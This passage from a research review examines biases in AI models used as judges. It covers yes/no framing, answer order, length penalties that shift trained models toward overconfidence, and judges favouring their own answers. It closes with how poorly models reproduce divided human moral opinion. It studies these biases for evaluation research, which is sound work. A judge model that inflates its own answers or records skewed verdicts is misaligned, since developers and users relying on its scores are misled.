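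The experiment separates a model's stance on a dilemma from its response to the form of the question. Huang first had each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales. The difference between the two ratings, from −1 to +1, is the model's stance on that dilemma. Each model then answered whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. The list of permitted answers put "yes" first half of the time and "no" first the other half. A model with a settled stance should answer yes to one question and no to the other. If it answers no to both, the form of the question has influenced it. Varying the wording and the printed order independently shows how much of the influence comes from the answer word itself and how much from its position in the list.

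Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning showed the largest effect, 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. This combined a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. These figures are less certain than most in the study because some of the model's answers were unusable. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same questions, at 0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it and wherever it appeared. Swapping the order of the options cannot reveal this kind of pull. Developers who ask a judge whether a reply is acceptable, and record only a yes or a no, may therefore also need to ask whether it is unacceptable.

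Huang describes the role of closeness with a formula. If θ is the model's stance, m the strength of the pull and s how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other, the chances of endorsing a given course under the two forms of the question are

P = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ + m)/s)) and P = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ − m)/s)).

With m and s both at 0.2, a model that is exactly undecided endorses the course 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. A model with a stance of 0.8 endorses it 99% of the time under the first form and 95% under the second. In the real answers, the gap between forms was likewise wide on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and almost zero where its view was settled.

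So the claim about close pairs holds on moral questions too, but the pair has to be close for the judge. People may be evenly divided on a question where a model strongly favours one answer. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. Its overall score showed little sign of bias, although the formula suggested two sizeable biases in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini was near a tie on 17 of the 18, and the yes–no wording still barely affected its answers, which is much stronger evidence of robustness than Gemini's score.

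In a swap test on value-laden pairs, a judge that strongly favours the view that grown children owe their parents their presence will choose the advice to move home in both orders. It will pass the test, and so will a judge that strongly favours the opposite view. A low rate of reversals therefore shows that answer order rarely changes the judge's choice, but not that the judge is even-handed. The swap tests on chat answers and summaries don't show how common either kind of judge is, because Yagubyan's 29 tasks include only two on ethics, too few to analyse, and the other studies report no separate result for value-laden pairs.

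### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders, keep the verdict if the two runs agree, and record a tie if they don't. On 400 comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' question set, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer significant after Soumik corrected for the number of strategies tested. Combining the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement more, by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remained significant after the same correction. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and may not have gained at all.

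Comparing answers in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict works badly for a strongly biased judge. Zhang and colleagues' estimates give Claude Haiku 4.5 a bias of about 4.7 log-odds toward whichever summary comes second. If one summary is better by 1 log-odds unit, an unbiased judge would prefer it 73% of the time. Haiku would choose it about 2% of the time when it came first and almost always when it came second, so the two verdicts would conflict in about 97% of cases. Recording a tie prevents a false verdict, but the developer learns almost nothing from the two comparisons.

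Discarding the conflicting pairs also biases the training data when the verdicts will be used to train a model. The remaining pairs are mostly those on which the judge had a strong preference, so the data would over-represent those preferences on value questions and leave out the questions on which its verdicts conflicted. Keeping those pairs as ties, or training on the average of the two probabilities, would preserve the judge's uncertainty.

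Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that telling the judge to ignore the order of the scores in a rubric had almost no effect. Averaging over ten different orders improved agreement with human ratings. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement, while ten readings of the same order gave 8%. The improvement was largest for judges with a strong initial preference.

Huang instead let the model state its decision in free text and had a second model record it. Two transcribing models from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. They never recorded opposite decisions, and the results agreed well with the numerical ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). A developer could similarly ask a judge to describe the answer it prefers instead of naming it by letter. This would remove the bias toward particular words and labels, but the judge would still read one answer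 before the other.

### Penalising length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length after the judge has chosen between answers, by estimating what the win rate would be if they were equally long. In training, the correction has to be part of the reward, because the model will learn to produce whatever the reward favours. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for each word.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a length penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using a strong open reward model to supply the scores. They trained it with no penalty, with 4 points off for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words), and with 8 points off, repeating each setting four times. Average length fell from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 with the larger one. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual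 questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so an evaluation that relied on them would have missed the damage. Confidence and accuracy did not change during training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length, confidence and agreement with the user are correlated, and reward models give higher scores for several such features. When a developer reduces the reward for one, training shifts the model towards another. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it, and reward models already score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy across their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. The explanation is plausible,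 but the evidence for the rise in confidence is weaker than the evidence for the loss of accuracy, because the rise was small and came from one model trained with one reward model.

Developers can easily overlook the substitution because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. The model they then train will write different answers, and the new bias appears only in those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can show whether a bias has gone or moved, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof uses four cases with the same test answers and rewards but different starting models. All four have identical scores, but the outcomes after training range from real improvement to harm.

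They give the example of a published correction that fits a curve to the relation between reward and length. With all answers pooled, it cut the average correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037. But in training, a reward model compares answers to the same question. Within questions, four strong reward models penalised length after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had favoured or penalised it before.

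Lamparth and colleagues propose using the corrected reward to select answers or train a model, then measuring the resulting answers' quality, length, confidence and tendency to agree with the user. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had gone without another taking its place. Length-controlled win rates meet part of this standard because they use a model's own new answers, but they do not track confidence or agreement with the user. Even tracking all of these would miss biases in features that nobody thought to measure.

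A more targeted correction changes the reward model's internal activity. Fein and colleagues compared this activity on wordy and concise answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it. When they used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five models. The same technique could not reduce the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong without also reducing the reward for agreeing with users who were right, or causing other losses.

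That failure matters on personal questions, where length and agreement are connected. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post in the study, Reddit users had decided that the writer was at fault. Replies that an AI judge labelled as siding with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length would therefore tend to favour replies that tell people they were right. In the training experiment, the measure of agreement with users did not change significantly, but the model was not trained on moral conflicts, and nobody has yet reported an experiment that does this.

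## Experiments on whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure than the effects of order or length, because a judge that keeps choosing its own answers may have written the better ones. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to control for answer quality, and some of these methods have considerably reduced the measured bias. Some judges still favour their own answers by a wide margin, and why they do so matters when the answers express values.

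### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) offered an early explanation. According to Chae and colleagues, the study used summaries of news articles and found that the better a judge could identify its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text. This suggested that judges recognise their own work and favour it because it is theirs. A correlation can't prove that, because a model with a distinctive style might find its own text easy to identify and also favour it for an unrelated reason.

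Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges may favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, because it tends to generate tokens to which it gives a high probability. Judges rated low-perplexity answers higher than human raters did, according to the summary of the result in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). On this explanation, a judge would favour another model's text just as much if it were equally predictable, whether or not the judge could tell who wrote it.

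If familiarity is the whole cause, self-preference should vanish when a judge's own answers and other models' answers have similar perplexity. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with nine open-weight judges. Each judge decided whether an answer met a single criterion, such as whether a computer program would pass a particular test. The researchers measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated model families. A judge that wrongly passes 12% of the failures in its own answers and 8% of those in answers from unrelated families has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

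Among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48, so familiarity did not fully explain the preference. On medical conversations it was only 1.03. Pombal and colleagues also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On its own programs, the ratio was 1.88 where the judge recognised its work and 0.72 where it did not. This supports the recognition explanation, but a judge may also identify a program as its own because it rates the program as correct.

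### Subtracting a gold judgment

Neither explanation accounts for the possibility that the judge's answers are better. To address this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself minus the share that a gold judgment awards to it. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The gold judgment gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself, even though the two models' verdicts alone would suggest mild self-preference.

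The gold judgment was a majority vote of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. To validate it, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers to general requests. The larger of two Llama models won 66% of pairs by the gold vote and 63% by the human vote. But the gold and human votes agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs, which at those win rates gives a kappa of about 0.43. Errors in both directions largely cancelled out in the totals, which might not happen with other pairs of models.

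A poor judge can also score high on this measure without favouring its own answers. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time against a much stronger rival, and the small model picks winners at random. It will choose its own answers half the time, which is 42 points above the gold judgment. Chen and colleagues reported a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B against Llama-3.1-70B, and only 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. They concluded that larger models are less biased, but random voting by the small model would produce a similar contrast.

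### Comparing a judge's failures with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test that separates self-preference from poor judging. They start by splitting a judge's votes for itself into deserved and undeserved ones. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is better according to the gold judgment. Let d be how often the judge votes for itself when its answer is better, and u how often it does so when its answer is worse. The gap between its votes and the gold judgment is then

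bias = (1 − a)u − a(1 − d).

Suppose the judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and it votes for itself in 85% of those and in 40% of the rest. It then votes for itself when it shouldn't in 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 of all comparisons, and fails to vote for itself when it should in 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The bias is the difference, 0.07. If the 85% were 73%, the bias would be almost zero, and the judge would look unbiased even though it still wrongly voted for itself in 16% of all comparisons.

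Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on u, the undeserved votes, and ask how many of them depend on the answer being the judge's own. A model that fails a question may also be unable to tell good answers to it from bad ones. To separate this from self-preference, they find a proxy, another model whose answer to the same question also lost to the same rival. The judge then compares the proxy's answer with the rival's, so neither answer is its own. If it votes for the proxy's losing answer 35% of the time and its own losing answer 40% of the time, the excess self-preference is 0.05. If the judge's answer loses in 40% of all comparisons, this adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 in unearned credit overall.

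*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies this test to reruns of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets covering mathematics, code, reading, translation, news summaries and open-ended requests. The judge saw every pair in both orders. The best-known result is that uncertainty explains 89.6% of measured self-preference, but the published descriptions of that figure conflict. According to the introduction, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of the effect. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier results remain statistically significant and cover 89.6% of the effect, which is close to the opposite. The lay summary says that true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

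The main results table supports the introduction. It lists 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and in the 50 that don't involve news summaries, subtracting the proxy votes reduces the undeserved self-votes by an average of 89.6%. This average includes cases where the judge backed the proxy more often than itself, which count as reductions of over 100%. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, which still supports the conclusion that most undeserved self-votes would also have gone to another model's poor answer. The excess of self-votes over proxy votes remains significant in 28 of the 54 combinations.

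Some judges also have a large excess that can't be seen in an average. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, with Llama-3.1-70B as the rival. The proxy rate is the self-vote rate minus the published excess.

| Judge | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for a proxy's losing answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
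| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model votes at random, whoever wrote the answer. Larger models vote for their own losing answers less often, but more of those votes are specific to their own answers. The 32-billion-parameter model votes for its own losing answers about twice as often as for other models' losing answers. Chen and colleagues had concluded from the same data that bias falls as models grow. Models from other families also favour their own losing answers over other models' on these requests, including Gemma-2-9B by 22.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 6.8.

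### How equal are the equal answers?

The proxy test treats two losing answers as about equally bad, but the gold judgment shows only that both lost. A strong model tends to lose narrowly. If its proxies lost badly, the judge would be right to choose its own answer more often, and the test would count this as excess self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report that judges and their proxies had similar win rates overall (a correlation of 0.85).

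Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests with stricter matching. When they used only proxies that had given the same wrong final answer, Qwen2.5-32B's excess was 11.8 points, close to the 11.6 with all proxies. When they used only the two proxies closest to it in overall accuracy, the excess fell to 3.9 points, with a standard error of 3.9. They describe the results as consistent, but for this judge the second check removes most of the evidence. In that check, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell less, from 12.8 points to 7.9. There is no such check for the open-ended requests in the table.

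On news summaries, the material Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 backed the proxies' losing summaries about 18 to 23 points more often than their own. The opposite mismatch may explain this surprising result. Several proxies were newer models, such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 for GPT-4, and even their losing summaries may have been better than the judge's. The result therefore removes support for self-preference in these two judges, but it does not show that they are biased against themselves.

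The significance tests may also make the results look more certain than they are, because they may have treated repeated losses as independent. The table lists 1,476 losses for Qwen2.5-0.5B against a single rival, although Chen and colleagues sampled only 500 requests, so some losses probably appear several times, once for each proxy.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) matched answers by quality score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often each model chose its own answer from an equal pair, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs the model had not written. More capable models were often no less biased, and in some comparisons they were more biased.

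The answers are matched more finely than the scores justify, because the two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on over half of them. Random scoring errors can make strong models look biased. Suppose one model usually earns a 9 and another a 7, and both get an 8 on some question. The scorers may well have underrated the stronger model's answer and overrated the other. If so, the stronger model is right to prefer its own. Yang and colleagues had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and the experts agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable for close cases but still leaves about one pair in five wrong.

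Having the judge compare answers on one dimension at a time reduced the bias in this study by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to reason before it votes is less reliable. When Roytburg and colleagues tried it, Qwen2.5-14B's excess on mathematics rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's excess on general-knowledge questions fell from 10.3 to −4.8. Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of following instructions. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63, although the margins of error overlap.

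### Labels and reworded answers

If judges favour their own answers partly because they recognise them, telling a judge that it wrote an answer should raise the score it gives, even when this is false. Chae and colleagues tested this with selections from a list instead of written answers. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 story ingredients, such as events and settings, and repeated the task 30 times. Every model chose from the same sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

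The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. Most of this gap came from differences in quality. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

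Labels affected scores much more than actual authorship did. Judges gave selections labelled "your own selection" an average of 4.92 when they had made them and 4.91 when they had not. With the label "another language model", the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

Real model names seem to have a different effect. Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank answers to medical questions, first without names and then with the model's name above each answer. Revealing the names weakened self-preference by 0.09 places in a ranking of eight. A judge may not recognise a name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" as its own, and the model's reputation can also influence the ranking. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several companies' judges and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Hiding names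 is a sensible precaution against both effects, but it can't remove a preference that appears in blind tests.

Changing the wording of an answer can hide its author's style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words with synonyms and found that self-preference fell. When they neutralised the differences in style more fully, it came back. This may be because their questions included multiple-choice reading questions. A judge that misread the passage and chose the wrong option will probably still prefer that option after the explanation is reworded. In Roytburg and colleagues' proxy test on the same reading questions, two of three judges backed other models' wrong answers at least as often as their own, which fits this explanation. The third, Llama 4 Scout, still favoured its own by 6.5 points.

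Chen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. When that style was "attractive", Llama-3.1-8B's bias, measured against the gold judgment, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Style may explain the drop, but a skilled rewriter could also have brought the two answers closer in quality. A judge that votes partly at random would then have less room to depart from the gold judgment, so its bias score would fall even if its preferences had not changed.

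### Criteria with right answers

Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas", so they did not need a panel of models. Most of their 12 judges were still more lenient towards their own answers. The effect was usually small and uncertain on instructions of this kind, but it was often clear on tests of computer code, where GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed in its own program as in an unrelated model's. That ratio exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of tests. When the researchers compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both programs had failed, the ratio fell but was still between 5 and 12. This method matches the answers more closely than comparing two that lost to the same rival.

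Judges showed less self-preference when they assessed answers against separate criteria than when they chose between two answers. They also favoured models related to them. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark failed tests as passed in programs from its own model family as in programs from unrelated ones. Judges can also favour models trained on text that the judges generated, an effect called preference leakage. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced GPT-5's ratio on code from 20 to about 4 but did not eliminate self-preference.

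The researchers then tested judges on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma-3-4B gave itself nearly 11 more. Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on others'. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that concern communication or emergency referrals, or that describe a fault, than on most others. A judge has to interpret what counts as good communication with a patient, just as it would have to interpret what counts as respect for a user's family obligations.

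### Eight judges and the same medical answers

Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answers. Eight models answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. The researchers measured self-preference as the difference between the rank a judge gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The ranks below are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

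| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

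GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges ranked them in the middle. The difference was much smaller for Claude Opus 5, but its answers could rise by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. The differences therefore show that all eight judges favour their own answers, but they can't be used to rank the judges fairly by bias.

The choice of measure can reverse the result for a single judge. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals' answers. It probably scored all answers severely. Removing the written scoring criteria left the average difference about the same, at 1.26 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

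These results come from much newer models than Roytburg and colleagues tested, and they show that self-preference has not disappeared as judges have improved. They don't show that the judges were wrong, because the standard is the seven other models and the physicians' review is still incomplete. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol favours brief answers with a clear recommendation, and the other models favour full lists of possible diagnoses. Sol would write brief answers and rank them higher than the panel does, even without recognising them as its own. The experiment can't show whose standard is better for patients.

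### Answers that share the judge's values

The same problem is more serious with value-laden responses, because a judge may favour the moral view in its own answers. Suppose a model's training has inclined it towards independence, and it is asked about the daughter deciding whether to move home. It recommends paid help, and as a judge it prefers answers that do the same. It will often choose its own answer, but it would choose the same advice from any other model. Hiding names or rewording the answer won't change this, because the judge is responding to the advice itself.

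The proxy test would give different results for this judge depending on which proxies the researcher found, even though the judge's behaviour stayed the same. Suppose the judge backs its own losing answers 40% of the time. It backs other models' losing answers 40% of the time if they favour independence and 20% of the time if they favour duty. Its excess self-preference is then zero if all the proxies favour independence, 0.10 if they are evenly mixed, and 0.20 if they all favour duty.

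Chae and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that judges always favour answers that match their own choices. The models they tested had recognisable tastes in story ingredients, but in blind scoring they did not give higher ratings to selections that matched those tastes. This result may not extend to value-laden responses, because the scoring criteria covered originality and coherence, and a taste in plots may have little in common with a moral view that a developer has deliberately trained into a model.

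A gold judgment doesn't settle the matter either, because on open-ended questions it usually comes from other models. Chen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Pombal and colleagues in their medical test all used models for it, as did Roytburg and colleagues, who warn that such labels may carry biases unrelated to authorship. The judge's votes for paid help will count as deserved if the panel leans towards independence and as undeserved if it leans towards duty.

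Agreement within the panel is weak evidence that its verdicts are right. Pombal and colleagues examined 1,850 pairs of a program and a test, drawn from code tests that every model's program had failed, so any verdict of "passed" was a mistake. Five judges from different families agreed more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15), which means they tended to make the same mistakes. On a value question, such a shared leaning would look like consensus. Including models from the judge's own family in the panel can also hide self-preference. On HealthBench, GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 1.00 when its own vote was part of the gold judgment and 1.26 when the researchers excluded its family.

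A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would have the judge and another model each write one case for paid help and one for moving home. The judge would then compare the two cases for paid help and, separately, the two for moving home. Both answers in each pair would give the same advice, so shared values could no longer explain a preference for its own answer. Having the judge compare its own two cases would show how strongly it favours one kind of advice. The experiment would still need a gold judgment of which model had argued each case better, but people who disagree about what the daughter owes her father may find it easier to agree on that.

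## How often judges and people agree on moral and subjective questions

A judge that matches human raters 85% of the time could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how often the raters match one another. Raters often disagree on moral questions, so a judge's agreement rate means little unless it is reported with the raters' agreement rate.

It also matters whether the model is judging an act or a reply. A researcher can ask a model whether the daughter would be wrong to stay where she is, or show it two replies to her and ask which is better. AI judges do the second task. A model that thinks she should go home may still prefer the reply about paid help because it is clearer or kinder. The largest comparisons of models with people on moral questions concern acts, so they apply to AI judges only to the extent that a model's moral views carry over into its choice between replies.

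### Verdicts on short moral cases

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models to judge acts and claims in 500 items from ETHICS, an established collection of short moral scenarios, with 100 items from each of five domains. The questions were whether an act was wrong (commonsense), whether an excuse released someone from a duty (deontology), whether a person's expectation was reasonable (justice), which of two outcomes was better (utilitarianism), and whether someone's behaviour showed a certain trait (virtue). Three people from a pool of five labelled each item.

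Two annotators gave the same label 88.1% of the time. The table shows how often five of the seven models matched the majority of the three annotators, in percent.

| Model | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarian | Virtue | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 85.0 | 88.7 |
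| ChatGPT 5.2 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 92.0 | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 12B | 91.0 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 88.0 | 78.5 |

With about 100 items in each domain, differences of three or four points could easily be chance, but some gaps are too large for that. Gemma 12B did no better than guessing on the utilitarian items, although it scored 78.5% overall. Every model in the table did worse on justice than on commonsense morality. In one justice item, a man says he deserves his customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, while the three strongest models and both Gemma models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the annotators saw a fair return for good service, while the models looked for something more like a formal entitlement.

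The three strongest models have a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.85, compared with 0.755 for the annotators, even though the raw agreement rates are almost the same. The published numbers imply chance agreement of about 51% for the annotators but only 22% for the models. Every item has two possible labels, so two raters who use them at similar rates agree by chance at least half the time. The calculation for the models probably pooled the labels from all five domains, which lowers the chance rate by including labels that don't apply to a given item. At a chance rate of 51%, the best model's kappa would be about 0.77, close to the annotators'.

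### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Some researchers hold that good AI judges already agree with human raters at least as often as the raters agree with each other. The best-known evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with people on general chat questions slightly more often than people agreed with each other. On a quick reading, the 88.9% and 88.1% figures on the ETHICS items also support this view. If this view is right, a developer would gain very little by paying for more human ratings.

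A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still seriously misrepresent how their views are divided. Suppose 60% of people prefer the reply recommending paid help and 40% prefer the reply that tells the daughter to go home. Two people picked at random will make the same choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always picks paid help will agree with a random person 60% of the time, eight percentage points more often, and will match the majority label every time. But only 60% of people chose paid help, so the judge's distribution of verdicts is off by 40 percentage points.

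| Judge | Matches the majority label | Agrees with a random person | Distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks paid help every time | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| Picks paid help 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0 points |
| Picks by tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 10 points |

The judge that reproduces the split exactly scores much worse on either measure of agreement than the judge that ignores the minority. A developer who used these measures to choose between them would always pick the one that ignores the minority.

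In training, a hundred human votes on this pair would act like a soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 and produce only a small gap between the two replies' scores. A hundred verdicts from the one-sided judge would act like a hard label, as if nobody could reasonably prefer the other reply.

Whether this is a fault depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. If they supply evidence about a fact, their minority votes are mostly errors, and exceeding the agreement between individual raters is a real achievement for the judge. If they represent a divided public, the judge should reproduce the minority votes too.

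A majority is also easier to match than a single person, even in data where people mostly agree. On the ETHICS items, pairwise agreement of 88.1% among three annotators implies that all three agreed on about 82% of items. A typical annotator therefore matched the majority about 94% of the time, well above the best model's 88.9%. That comparison favors the annotators, because each one's own vote helps form the majority. It would be fairer to use the model's agreement with a single annotator, but the published totals only place that figure somewhere between 83% and 90%, so they don't show whether the best model agrees with people more or less often than people agree with each other.

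### Measuring the split itself

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how well models reproduce the distribution of human opinion on an act. Their dilemmas came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers say who was in the wrong. Because models have probably seen much of the forum in training, the researchers used posts from the second half of 2024, had GPT-4o-mini retell each one in neutral terms, and discarded any that the model could still trace to the forum. They kept 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each.

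For each dilemma, they asked a model for its verdict as many times as there were human verdicts. The gap is the difference between two shares:

gap = | share of people who call the act acceptable − share of model runs that call it acceptable |.

A gap of 0 means the model's runs split exactly as people do. In the 60–40 example, the one-sided judge has a gap of 0.40.

Across all dilemmas, the gap averaged about 0.25 for the GPT models and between 0.29 and 0.34 for most of the others. A panel that drew its verdicts from all ten models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not help.

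The GPT models' overall score is no better than two crude strategies would get. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into five bands of nearly equal size by the share of people who gave the more common verdict, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a gap of about 0.45 in the most divided band and 0.05 in the most united one, for an average of about 0.25. A model that tossed a coin would do well on the divided dilemmas and badly on the united ones, and would also average about 0.25.

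Where at least 90% of people agreed, the models matched them well. The gap grew as people became more divided, reaching about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models on the most evenly split dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". This is much closer to always giving the majority answer than to answering at random, although always giving the majority answer would have produced an even larger gap. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

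The gap also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Russo and colleagues report their main results at a temperature of 1. At 0, where a model gives almost the same output each time, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34 and the panel's from 0.22 to 0.29. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a judge's verdicts repeatable may therefore also move them further from the human distribution.

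Repeated runs of a single model are not a population, so the measure may not show whether the model has learned that people are divided. A model might give the same verdict each time it is asked for its own, even if it could accurately report the division. But if developers use the verdicts as training labels, only the verdicts reach the next model, and any information about the division is lost unless the developers ask for it and record it.

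Russo and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving the model different values on each run. They estimated how often people invoke each value in dilemmas on a given topic, used those frequencies to draw a small weighted set of values at random, and told the model to judge by that set. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and the gap on the most divided dilemmas fell from 31 points to 5. Giving the model the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a framework from psychology, brought no improvement.

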